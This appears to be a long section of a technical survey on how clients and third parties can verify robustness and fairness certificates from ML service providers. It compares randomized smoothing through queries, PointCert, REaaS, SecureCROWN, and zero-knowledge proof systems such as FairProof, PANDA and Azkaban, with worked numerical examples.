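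The argument is much weaker when only the client relies on the certificate. A patient who wants to know whether a second opinion is stable would deceive nobody else by using too few noisy copies. The patient could still make mistakes, but the provider can reduce them by publishing recommended parameters or software, without running the procedure itself. The greater risk to the patient is that a provider running the certification would skip the work.

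Even where the argument is strong, Phoenix puts only part of it into practice, because only the client can decrypt the result. Everyone wants this for the diagnostic service. For a loan, however, the bank depends on the applicant to report truthfully whether its model approved the application. An applicant who decrypts a refusal or an abstention could claim an approval, and Jovanović and colleagues include no proof of correct decryption that would expose the lie. The bank also has no record of how many applications its model certified, refused or passed to staff. It can show an auditor the model and parameters it uses, but it cannot prove from its own records that the decisions people received were the certified ones.

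## The case for the client running certification

A client that runs randomized smoothing itself does not have to trust the provider to add the noise, count the votes or report the radius correctly. This matters most when the client suffers the harm from a wrong answer. If a diagnostic service gives a patient an all-clear that a small change in the input would reverse, the patient may go untreated, but the provider is still paid. The provider also benefits from favourable certificates because they make its service look reliable, while the patient gains nothing from an overstated one.

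The client may also know better which changes to the input are plausible. A hospital can scan the same test object twenty times, measure how much the images differ, and choose a certification radius that covers those differences. The provider receives only the scan and may not know which machine produced it.

### Smoothing through ordinary queries

To use smoothing, the client chooses the noise level, draws the noise on its own computer, sends each noisy copy of its input as an ordinary query and runs the test on the answers.

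In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) certified predictions as clients of four commercial image services, run by Microsoft Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. None of the companies reveals its model. The test used 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 noisy copies of each, so one set of certificates took 10,000 queries per service.

The budget ruled out more copies, which limits the radius. With σ = 0.25 and an error level of 0.001, even 100 identical answers support a radius of only about 0.38, and reaching 0.80 would take 10,000.

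A client might prefer a certificate for the service's ordinary answer, but queries alone cannot generally provide one, because the model could answer differently at an input near x that the client has not tried. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) analyses certification by a third party with a limited number of queries, and shows that for some simple families of classifiers the number needed has no upper limit. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the usual alternative, which is to certify the smoothed classifier. The client then has to act on the majority vote instead of the ordinary answer.

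### Models that never saw noise in training

Most commercial models have not learned to classify noisy images, and the client cannot retrain them. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the provider's model. The client adds noise to the image, runs the denoiser on its own computer and sends the result to the provider.

A denoiser trained only to reproduce the original image gives mediocre certificates. It works better if it is also trained to produce images that the classifier labels the same way as the originals. This requires gradients from the classifier, which an online service does not supply. Salman and colleagues used publicly available networks as stand-ins and found that the resulting denoisers also worked with models not used in training. The denoised images had strange artefacts, but the certificates improved.

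The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that a standard 50-layer network classified correctly with a certificate at each radius.

| Set-up | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, query access only | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser, with access to the weights | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |

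On ImageNet, the client lost little by not seeing the weights and much more by not controlling the training. The weights mattered more on CIFAR-10, where at radius 0.5 the client certified 20% of images with query access alone and 41% with the weights. On the four commercial services, using either kind of denoiser worked better than using none.

Later work has tried to make the denoiser easier to obtain. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022) trains it by querying the service and estimating the unavailable gradients from changes in the output. Another option is a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that denoising in several steps is slow and accumulates errors, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image.

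The guarantee covers the denoiser and the provider's model together, "not the old pretrained classifier" (Salman et al.). So two hospitals that query the same service with different denoisers are certifying different classifiers. They could get different answers for the same scan, both with valid certificates.

### Dividing the work in PointCert

Clients can also compute certificates without noise. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space, such as those a self-driving car's laser scanner produces. The client divides the cloud into 400 parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that spreads the points evenly and always assigns the same point to the same part. The model classifies each part, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

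An attacker who adds or deletes one point affects only one part, so they can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up. Altering a point can affect two parts and so move two votes. Suppose "car" gets 250 votes and "tree" gets 100, and ties go to "car". The certificate then holds for up to 75 added or deleted points, or up to 37 altered ones. The certificate has no probability of error, and anyone who repeats the procedure with the same cloud and model gets the same result.

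Zhang and colleagues compare three ways to divide the work:

- **Scenario I:** The provider trains an ordinary model, and the customer sends it the parts. The model often misclassifies them, because a part with about 25 points looks very different from a complete object.
- **Scenario II:** The provider trains its model on such parts.
- **Scenario III:** The provider trains an ordinary model, and the customer adds a network that fills in the missing points before each query.

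Certified accuracy was highest when the provider trained on parts of point clouds. On a standard dataset, it reached 79% against an attacker who could change up to 50 of 10,000 points, while ordinary smoothing certified nothing against the same attacker. Adding the client's own network narrowed the gap between Scenarios I and II. As with images, a client can certify an uncooperative provider's model, but gets better certificates if the provider trains the model for certification.

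Scenario III could also cause a dispute, because the customer copies the provider's model. Without access to the weights, the customer trains a "student" model to imitate the provider's scores and uses the student's gradients to train the network. This worked about as well as having the weights, but providers withhold scores because they fear this kind of copying.

### REaaS: certifying the client's own classifier

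In the arrangements so far, the provider's model makes the final prediction. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) considers a service that supplies only an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The client trains its own small classifier on these vectors. A hospital could use a general-purpose encoder to build a classifier for one rare disease.

If the service returns only feature vectors, the client cannot use linear bound propagation, because it lacks the encoder's weights. It can use smoothing, but it must query the service for every noisy copy. In Qu and colleagues' set-up, this took 25 queries for each training image and 100,000 for each image the client wanted to certify.

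REaaS (Robust Encoder as a Service) adds a second interface, which converts a radius for the feature vector into a radius for the image. Certification then takes three steps:

1. The client sends the image x and receives its feature vector v.
2. The client certifies its own classifier at v, with any method it likes. The result is a radius R_F, and any change to v smaller than R_F leaves the prediction the same.
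3. The client sends x and R_F to the second interface. The provider returns a radius R such that any change to x smaller than R changes v by less than R_F.

R is therefore a certified radius for the image. For a toy encoder that computes v = 4x, a feature radius of 2 gives an image radius of 0.5.

For a real encoder, the provider finds R by binary search, starting with the range from 0 to 10. In each round, it tests the midpoint by using CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, to bound how far each number in v could move if the image changed by that much. If the combined movement is below R_F, the provider searches the upper half of the range next, and otherwise the lower half. After 14 rounds the range is narrower than 0.001, and the provider returns its lower end. Because the CROWN bounds may be loose, the result can be smaller than necessary but never too large.

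The client needs one query per training image and two per certified image. It can still use smoothing in step 2 because it adds the noise to the feature vector on its own computer.

Qu and colleagues measured the average certified radius, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The encoder was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the client's classifier had a different task.

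| Client's task | Plain service, smoothing | REaaS, smoothing | REaaS, CROWN | Client holds the encoder, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.188 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.226 | 0.275 | 0.258 | 0.302 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.090 | 0.151 |

REaaS achieved somewhat higher certified accuracy than the plain service with a tiny fraction of the queries, and its advantage was largest at small radii. It also cut the provider's computing time per certified image from about 73 seconds to about one second.

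Two details make the comparison less favourable to REaaS. The plain service still did reasonably well with 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, reaching an average radius of 0.132 on CIFAR-10. It also used a standard encoder, while the REaaS provider had trained its encoder to react little to small changes in the image. When Qu and colleagues used a standard encoder with the second interface, the average radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.020. So the interface reduces the number of queries, but without the special training the client gets almost no certificate. The encoder was also small, with five layers of weights, and took images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

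An experiment by Qu and colleagues supports the claim that the client's knowledge of its input matters. The client had 64-by-64-pixel images, which the provider shrank to fit the encoder. Shrinking an image also shrinks any change to it, and the average radius with CROWN rose from 0.138 to 0.303. The same radius therefore means different things for clients with different image sizes.

REaaS also requires some of the trust in the provider that client-side certification was supposed to remove. Only the provider can compute R, and a client who receives 0.5 cannot tell whether the true bound was 0.1. The client could test the radius by altering the image slightly, requesting the new feature vector and checking how far the vector has moved. A movement of R_F or more would prove the radius wrong, but passing any number of these tests would not prove it correct. The client also sends the provider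 its images in readable form, and Qu and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

### Certificates for newer systems

The certification method of Zargarbashi and colleagues reduces the client's queries from 2,000 to 51, including 50 for the vote over noisy copies that picks the answer. If the client runs the full procedure whenever this shorter check does not certify an input, it needs 829 queries on average and certifies 72% of ImageNet photographs, slightly more than ordinary smoothing. But the client first has to calibrate the check on inputs that resemble its future ones and that the provider did not train on. A hospital can use recent scans, but a patient with a single scan has nothing to calibrate with.

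For text, small changes are replaced words, and adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models that classify text by bounding how far the vote share can move when an attacker replaces a given number of words. If the leading class has 90% of the votes and the bound is 30 percentage points, it keeps at least 60% and therefore its majority. The bound depends on how reliably the method recovers the meaning of a damaged sentence, as well as on the vote count.

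Other work certifies how often a system fails instead of whether one answer is stable. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) bounds how often an AI agent succeeds when distracting tools are available, using 1,000 trials per bound. A language model helps judge each trial and agreed with human judges on 93% of 200 outcomes. Correcting its mistaken passes moved the bounds in two tests by up to 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same kind of interval to the failure rate of a control policy under random noise. Both methods need only queries, but neither rules out a failure caused by a well-chosen small change.

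### What the client's count assumes

All these counts require the outcomes to be independent and follow the same distribution, a condition that *CORE-RL* states. A smoothing client can ensure this for the noise, but it cannot see how the provider produces the answers.

Suppose the provider saves computation by storing answers and reusing them for images that look nearly the same. The client sends 100 noisy copies of a scan with σ = 0.25, and the model would classify 60% of such copies as "healthy". The provider classifies the first copy and returns the same answer for the other 99. There is a 60% chance that the client counts 100 votes for "healthy" and certifies a radius of 0.38, when the true radius is 0.06. The client has followed the procedure correctly and believes that the probability of a false certificate is 0.1%.

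The smoothing guarantee still holds if a provider sends dark images to one model and bright ones to another, or picks between two models at random for each query, as long as the choice depends only on the current image and on randomness drawn independently each time. Problems arise when an answer depends on earlier queries, on who is asking or on the time of day. If the provider replaces its model halfway through the run, for example, the count describes an average of the old and new models, and no later client will encounter that average.

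A provider can easily recognise a smoothing run because it consists of many noisy versions of one image. Averaging 100 of them reduces the noise to a tenth and reveals the original quite clearly. A malicious provider could then answer "healthy" every time, and the client's own calculation would certify a false diagnosis. An honest provider might mistake the run for an attack, since the attacks that Xue and colleagues studied also used hundreds of variants of one input. The client could make its queries less conspicuous by spreading them over several days, but the provider would then have more time to change the model.

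So running the test protects the client against skipped work and invented radii. It does not protect against invented answers.

### Checking that the promised model answers

In *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019) proposed early ways to catch a company that charges for an expensive model but answers with a cheap one. They mainly considered an intermediary that claims to pass queries on to a trusted supplier.

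If the supplier makes its model repeatable by publishing its random seed, the client can send the same inputs to the supplier and the intermediary. A single difference in the outputs shows that the intermediary is using a different model. Without a seed, the client can compare the two companies' accuracy on inputs with known labels. The supplier could also publish a tool that hides messages in ordinary-looking images so that only its own model can detect them. The client mixes these images with its normal queries, and an intermediary that uses another model will miss the messages.

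These checks rely on the provider being honest, so they don't help a client who doubts the provider itself. For such clients, Canim and colleagues suggest that the provider publish a robustness score based on how many queries an attack needs to push the model towards a chosen class. The client can then repeat the attack and compare the results. The score may reveal a weaker model, but it is not a certificate, because another attack might need fewer queries.

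Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested checks of this kind on language models. A common way to save money is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's text from the quantized model's text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of output distributions worked for some larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from a substitute model, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Comparing answers word for word also failed, because different services running the same model never produced identical text.

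The strongest software check compared the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. It works only if the provider reveals these probabilities and the client has its own copy of the model, so it cannot be used on a secret model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. They see more promise in special hardware that attests which model it is running, though the client must then trust the manufacturer.

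Model substitution happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known language models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to selected questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The audit covered only three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, and it supports no conclusion about official providers. Passing the fingerprint test also does not prove which model answered, or that the next query will reach the same model.

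Newer tests address some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of answers comes from a substitute when a reseller mixes models. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests, without a reference model, whether a provider did the amount of reasoning the client paid for.

All of these tests concern language models, whose long answers contain many clues. An image service that returns only a class gives the client much less evidence. Even a good test would not solve the caching problem, because the stored answer may come from the right model.

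Cai and colleagues describe another trick, in which the provider recognises test questions and uses the promised model only for those. If a smoothing client acts on the vote, the promised model has supplied both the answer and the certificate. But if the client certifies a few sample scans to decide whether to trust the service's ordinary answers, the provider can mislead it completely, because those answers come from a different model.

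### Certificates for oneself and certificates for others

When a patient certifies a private second opinion, nobody else relies on the result, so the main obstacles are the number of queries and whether the provider answers honestly.

An insurer that receives the same certificate has to worry about dishonesty as well as badly chosen parameters. The patient may have tried several noise levels and denoisers and reported only the most convenient result, or made up the count. The provider's records could show which noisy copies it answered, but not any attempts the patient made through a second account.

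The insurer could repeat the procedure with its own noise, but it would need access to the scan and another full set of queries. For a point cloud, repeating PointCert's procedure gives a more conclusive check. PointCert uses a hash function instead of random noise, so with the same number of parts, the insurer must get the same votes unless the provider has changed its model.

Many organisations fall between these two cases. A hospital is the client of a diagnostic service, but its patients rely on the certificates it computes. The hospital wants to avoid wrong diagnoses, for which it may be liable, but it also saves a radiologist's time whenever a scan passes, so it could be tempted to accept a smaller radius. The patient has to trust the hospital's count, just as a client of Phoenix has to trust the provider's.

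## Computing or proving a certificate without trusting one party

A client of Phoenix must trust that the provider ran the smoothing procedure, and a client who smooths through ordinary queries must trust that the provider's answers are genuine. Cryptography offers two ways to avoid relying on this trust. The provider and the client can compute the certificate together without revealing their secrets to each other, or the provider can compute it alone and attach a proof that others can check.

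Researchers have built systems of both kinds. The joint computation hides the client's input but would not expose a provider who cheats, whereas the proofs expose a false certificate but let the provider read the input.

### Computing the bound from secret shares

SecureCROWN (Song et al., 2026) runs linear bound propagation on secret shares. The provider secret-shares its weights, and the client secret-shares its input, the radius and a list that marks the class it wants to certify and one rival class. The radius limits the change in each pixel or attribute separately, unlike the Euclidean distance that randomized smoothing uses. Both parties know the number of layers in the network and their sizes.

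To multiply two shared numbers, the parties use random numbers that a third party, the dealer, has prepared in advance. Suppose they hold shares of 7 and 5, and the dealer has given them shares of two random numbers, 3 and 2, and of their product, 6. The parties reveal the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3. These give nothing away, because neither party knows the random numbers. The product is then

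7 × 5 = 6 + (3 × 3) + (4 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 35.

The last term uses only the revealed differences, and each of the other terms is either a shared number or a shared number times a revealed difference. Each party can therefore compute its share of the result alone. The random numbers can be used only once, so the dealer has to supply new ones for every multiplication.

### One formula for every neuron

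CROWN replaces each neuron's ReLU with straight lines chosen according to the neuron's range, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. The lines have slope 1 if the range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and u/(u − l) if it includes zero. Neither party may know l or u, so they can't test which case applies as an ordinary program would, and a separate secure comparison for every neuron would take too long.

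Song and colleagues use one formula for all three cases:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + s).

The constant s is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. The formula gives 5/5.0001, or almost 1, for a range from 2 to 5, and 0 for a range from −5 to −2. For −1 to 3, the range in the toy network, it gives 3/4.0001, close to the correct 0.75. The parties follow the same steps each time, so the steps reveal nothing about the neuron.

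They evaluate ReLU with keys from the dealer, which let each party compute a share of the answer. To divide by d, they look up a rough value w for 1/d and improve it by computing w(2 − dw), which roughly doubles the number of accurate digits. If d is 4 and w is 0.24, the result is 0.2496.

Because of the constant s, the upper line is not strictly an upper bound on ReLU. For the range from −1 to 3, its slope is slightly below 0.75, so at z = 3 the line reaches only 2.999925, while ReLU equals 3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change a verdict when the margin is close to zero. It changed none in their tests, even with s set to 0.1, but they have not yet corrected the formula. A careful client would treat a margin barely above zero as an abstention.

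### What the margin reveals

At the end, the provider sends its share of the certified margin to the client, who adds the two shares. A positive margin means the model cannot predict the rival class for any input within the radius. The provider learns nothing about the input, the radius, the classes or the result.

Each run compares the predicted class with one other class, so a complete certificate for a handwritten digit needs nine margins. If all nine are positive, they also show that the model predicts that digit for the unaltered input, because that input lies within the radius.

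The client learns only the margin, but this is a precise number, and the client chooses the radius in secret. With a radius close to zero, the bounds become almost exact, and the margin is almost equal to the difference between two raw scores. A curious client can therefore use SecureCROWN to obtain the kind of information that Phoenix withholds to prevent model theft. This is not a leak under the security proof, because the margin is the client's intended output. A further sign test on the shares could reduce the output to "certified" or "not certified".

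### Running times and traffic

Song and colleagues tested fully connected ReLU networks on handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each run took 0.1 to 200.5 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The largest network had ten layers of 200 neurons, or about 0.9 million weights, and took at least 151 seconds.

The parties exchanged 0.77 MB for the smallest network and 604 MB for the largest. The dealer's material was far larger, from 39 MB to 31 GB. The dealer can produce it before a query arrives, but each query uses up a fresh portion.

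The system's verdict matched ordinary CROWN's in every test, including many cases near the boundary between certification and abstention, so it also has CROWN's weaknesses. On a digit network with five layers of 256 neurons, it certified half of the images at a radius of 0.015 (about 4 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and none at 0.1. On the largest photograph network, it certified 28 of 52 images at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

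### What semi-honest parties are trusted to do

SecureCROWN assumes that both parties are semi-honest. A malicious provider could share the weights of a different network, such as one that gives every input the same answer. Such a network is robust at any radius, and the client would receive a large positive margin for a model that the provider never uses.

Stronger protocols attach authentication codes to the shares so that a party who departs from the calculation is caught. Song and colleagues estimated how much time and traffic this protection adds by running the same verification in a general-purpose toolkit. For the digit network with five layers of 256 neurons, it raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. Their own semi-honest system needed 4.3 seconds and 113 MB for the same task. If protection increased both by the same factors, a run would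 take about 14 seconds and exchange about one gigabyte, but nobody has built that version yet.

Even this protection would not stop the provider from starting with the wrong weights, so the provider would also have to prove that its shares match a published commitment.

The dealer is another weak point. It learns nothing on its own, but if it revealed the random numbers to one party, that party could undo the masking and read the other's secrets. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the dealer with trusted hardware or with a preliminary protocol between the two parties.

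The client also cannot prove the result to anyone else. If a patient tells an insurer that the prediction for their scan had a positive margin, the insurer has no record to check, and the patient could have made up the number.

### FairProof and its limits

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can compute a certificate and prove it correct without the client's help, and the client can pass the proof on to others. In FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024), a bank calculates an applicant's fairness certificate and proves that it is correct.

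The calculation relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat walls. Within a region, each neuron stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. The search starts in the region containing the applicant's input. It repeatedly examines the nearest remaining wall and adds the walls of the region behind it to the list of walls to examine. The search ends when the nearest wall is one where the decision changes, and the distance to that wall is the certificate.

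To keep the proof short, the bank proves facts only about the regions that the search visited, and it measures the distance to the infinite plane containing a wall rather than to the wall itself. Finding the nearest point of the wall would take a complicated optimization. Suppose the applicant is at the point (0, 0) and the wall runs from (2, 1) to (4, 1). The true distance is about 2.24, but the line through the wall is only 1 away, so the certificate is 1. This method can make the certificate smaller than the true distance, but never larger.

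On a standard set of German credit data, Yadav and colleagues' FairProof took 1.17 minutes per certificate, and each certificate was 43.5 KB. But their networks were tiny, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues ran FairProof on larger networks for *Certified but Private* (2026). With two layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer, preparation took 32 minutes. Four of five proofs were unfinished after an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

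### How PANDA separates finding a bound from checking it

Zhong and colleagues replaced the search through regions with CROWN, whose running time grows much more slowly. Their system, PANDA, works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the input, the radius, the network's layout and the claim, for instance that the score for 7 stays above every other score.
2. The provider runs CROWN on its own computer, using whole numbers, and keeps all the intermediate results.
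3. The provider commits to the weights and to these results.
4. For each step of the calculation, the provider proves that the committed numbers fit together.
5. The verifier checks the proofs against the commitments.

Most of the saving comes from leaving the search for good lines outside the proof, so the provider has to prove only that each line is valid. This also removes an opportunity for cheating, because any valid line leads to a valid bound and a poor choice only weakens the provider's own certificate.

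For ReLU, the check only requires that the upper line meet the function at both ends of the neuron's range and that the lower line pass through zero with slope 0 or 1. In the toy network, the lower line 0.75z was too loose to certify the margin 0.2 + ReLU(z). A provider who tried a lower line with slope 0 could certify the prediction, because that line gives a bound of 0.2.

### Why four points are enough

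Some networks use smooth S-shaped functions, such as sigmoid or tanh, instead of ReLU. The provider then has to prove that a line az + b stays above a curve at every point from l to u. Checking a sample of points is not enough, because the line might dip below the curve between them.

The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at one end of the range, l or u, or at a point in between where the gap stops shrinking and begins to grow. At such a point in between, the curve has the same slope as the line, a. The slope of an S-shaped curve rises until z = 0 and falls afterwards, so it equals a at only two points, z₁ to the left of zero and z₂ to the right. (If a is the steepest slope of the curve, both points are zero.) A line that is above the curve at l, u, z₁ and z₂ is therefore above it everywhere in the range.

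Take tanh between −1.5 and 1.5 and two candidate lines with slope 0.6. The curve has this slope at about −0.745 and 0.745.

| z | tanh(z) | 0.6z + 0.01 | 0.6z + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.905 | −0.890 | −0.700 |
| −0.745 | −0.632 | −0.437 | −0.247 |
| 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 1.100 |

The line 0.6z + 0.01 is above the curve at both ends but far below it at 0.745, so it is not a valid upper bound. The line 0.6z + 0.2 passes the upper-bound check at all four points.

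If z₁ or z₂ lies outside the range, it does not matter whether the line is above the curve there. But a proof that skipped the point would reveal something about l and u, and these depend on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by using the same conditions in every case. The line must be on or above the curve at l, u and z₁, and the product

(u − z₂) × (line at z₂ − curve at z₂)

must not be negative. If z₂ is less than u, the first factor is positive, so the line has to be on or above the curve at z₂. If z₂ is greater than u, the first factor is negative and the condition holds when the line is below the curve.

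For example, the line joining the end points of the tanh curve between −1.5 and 0.2 has a z₂ of about 0.68, which is outside the range. The factors are about −0.48 and −0.08, so the product is about 0.04 and the line passes. Some valid lines fail the conditions, but Zhong and colleagues prove that every line CROWN chooses meets them. The conditions for lower lines mirror these.

### Proving times and proof sizes

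Zhong and colleagues measured these times on a single processor core:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Ordinary CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| Medical questions, 2 layers of 128, ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

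The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters, about three times as many as the largest network in the SecureCROWN tests. For the ReLU version, proving took about 500 times as long as running CROWN, and checking the proof took about 20 times as long. The slowdown is far greater for small networks, because CROWN finishes almost instantly on them while the proof has a fixed overhead.

On the FairProof model with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, PANDA took 35 seconds to produce a proof, and FairProof took 66. But FairProof's proof was smaller, at 19 KB compared with 4 MB for PANDA's, and took 0.02 seconds to check, compared with 1.2 seconds.

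One core could prove about 380 digit certificates a day, at 226 seconds each. This might be enough for a bank that makes a few hundred loan decisions a day, particularly since its model would probably be smaller. A diagnostic service would find it harder, because doubling the width of every layer can multiply the work by eight. The tests also used only fully connected networks, whereas image models usually have other structures.

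The times also exclude the work of hiding the model's weights, because Zhong and colleagues, for simplicity, implemented variants of their building blocks that don't hide them. They estimate that using zero-knowledge variants, which hide the weights, would increase the proving time by only a small factor, and they warn against using the present software to protect a confidential model.

### Rounding errors and Azkaban

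Most zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to round. PANDA multiplies each number by a scaling factor and drops the remainder. With a factor of 100, the number 3.47 becomes 347. To reduce the factor to 10, the provider computes

10 × 347 = 100 × 34 + 70

and stores 34, which stands for 3.4. It proves that the equation holds and that the remainder, 70, lies between 0 and 99, so it cannot round as it pleases.

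Even honest rounding can cause an error, since an upper bound of 3.47 may be too low once it is rounded to 3.4. The actual system keeps far more precision than this example, but small errors add up over many layers. A valid proof shows that the rounded numbers satisfy PANDA's conditions. It does not establish that the original floating-point model is robust, and Zhong and colleagues say they have not proved this even for the rounded model.

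PANDA's bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by an average of 0.01% for the largest ReLU network, 2.5% for its sigmoid version and 6.3% for its tanh version. PANDA also certified every claim in the tests, but these were all claims that CROWN had certified. The tests therefore show that rounding rarely prevents the provider from getting a valid certificate. They do not show how often rounding would lead PANDA to certify a claim that CROWN rejects, which is the error that could harm a client.

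*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) points out that proofs of ordinary predictions have the same difficulty. A certificate is more sensitive to it because the verdict depends on whether a margin is above or below zero.

Azkaban, a system Das, Ng and colleagues published in 2026, proves the results of DeepZono, a method that encloses all the values the neurons could take in a shape with flat, parallel sides. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban deals with rounding directly by tracking an interval around each rounded number, so the certificate provably remains sound. In the example above, the interval could run from 3.4 to 3.5, which contains 3.47.

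Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA is faster and produces much smaller proofs. They also suggest that Azkaban's intervals could be added to PANDA. A sound treatment of rounding is probably worth some extra time when a certificate is supposed to hold with certainty.

### What the commitment ties together

Like FairProof, PANDA guards against model swapping by tying every proof to a fixed commitment to the model.

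This works only if all applicants see the same commitment. A bank that gave each applicant a different commitment could swap models without breaking the cryptography. Yadav and colleagues did not implement the commitment in their system.

When an answer is certified, the certificate also shows whether the bank's decision came from the committed model, because it covers the applicant's own data as well as the data of similar people. If the bank refuses an application but supplies a certificate for "approve", the applicant can see that the two contradict each other.

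An answer without a certificate has no proven link to the promised model. As with any abstention, the lack of a proof does not show that the model is fragile, and the client cannot tell whether the provider tried to produce one. To establish the link, the provider would need a separate proof that it applied the model correctly. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson work on such proofs in *TeleSparse*.

Providers can also choose which certificates to publish, a risk Zhong and colleagues warn about. A hospital that sees ten valid proofs, for example, cannot tell how many other inputs failed.

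### Could a provider prove randomized smoothing?

PANDA, FairProof and Azkaban all certify without noise. A complete proof of randomized smoothing does not seem to exist yet, although it would be useful for models too large for linear bound propagation. Such a proof would have to cover the noise, the model's answer on every noisy copy and the final count.

The count is easy to prove, since it only has to reach a pass mark such as 112 out of 128, but proving the predictions takes more work. For one certificate, the provider would have to prove 160 predictions with Phoenix's digit settings, or 2,000 with the number of copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues use.

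The noise is harder because a dishonest provider could keep redrawing it until the votes came out as it wanted. Research on differential privacy, which adds noise to data or results to protect individuals, offers some of the necessary tools. In *PAC to the Future* (2026), a server computes Gaussian noise from a seed (a starting value) by a fixed method and can then prove that the noise has the announced spread. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a protocol in which the prover and the verifier together generate noise from an agreed distribution, and the noise remains under a commitment.

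If the noise comes from a seed, someone still has to choose the seed fairly. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) addresses this for clients who add noise to their own data. The client commits to its share of the randomness before it sees the server's share, and later proves that it used both.

For smoothing, the provider and the client could swap these roles. Suppose the provider commits to 52 and the client then sends 31. The seed is the remainder when their sum is divided by 100, here 83. The provider can no longer change its number, and the client did not know that number when choosing 31, so neither can control the seed. A provider could still abandon a run that was going badly and blame a technical fault, so the client would have to count abandoned runs as abstentions.

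*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, an undergraduate thesis by Han (2025), comes closest to a working system. It combines verifiable randomness with proofs of what the network computes, which avoids the computation needed for exact verification. In experiments on synthetic networks, the system distinguished fair models from unfair ones, and the time to check a proof stayed constant. But sampling alone gives a weaker guarantee than smoothing. Even if 1,000 random neighbours of an applicant get the same answer, another may get a different one. With smoothing, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the majority answer stays the same within the certified radius, up to the stated error probability.

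A client that wants a certificate only for itself could use the simpler arrangement of running ordinary client-side smoothing and having the provider attach a proof of correct inference to each answer. The client knows that its own noise is random, so it needs no proof of that. The proofs would stop the provider from reusing a stored answer, inventing one or changing the model halfway through. The client would still have to show the provider its noisy copies. An insurer would still have reason to doubt the client's noise, so a certificate for others would need the shared seed.

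### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who computes the certificate | Who learns what | Dishonesty it catches or prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Provider, on encrypted data | The client learns the result and the vote margin. The provider learns nothing about the input. | Prevents the client from choosing convenient parameters or skipping steps. Does not catch a cheating provider. |
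| Smoothing through ordinary queries | Client | The provider sees the noisy copies and can roughly reconstruct the input. The client sees one class per copy. | Prevents the provider from skipping the noise or inventing a radius. Does not catch invented answers. |
| PointCert | Client | The provider sees the parts of the point cloud. The client sees one class per part. | Prevents the provider from inventing a certified size. A third party with the same cloud can repeat the count and expose a false one. |
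| REaaS | Client and provider | The provider sees the input. The client learns its feature vector and the certified radius. | The client's tests may expose some false radii. |
| SecureCROWN | Client and provider, on secret shares | The client learns the certified margin. The provider learns nothing. | None, because both parties are assumed to be semi-honest. |
| FairProof | Provider, with a proof | The provider sees the input. The client learns the certificate but not the weights. | Catches false certificates, and model swapping if all clients see the same commitment. |
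| PANDA | Provider, with a proof | The provider and all verifiers see the input, the radius and the network's layout. A full zero-knowledge version would hide the weights. | Catches the same dishonesty as FairProof, but rounding could still make a certificate false. |
| Azkaban | Provider, with a proof | Verifiers learn that the certificate is valid but not the weights. | Catches false certificates and also accounts for rounding. |
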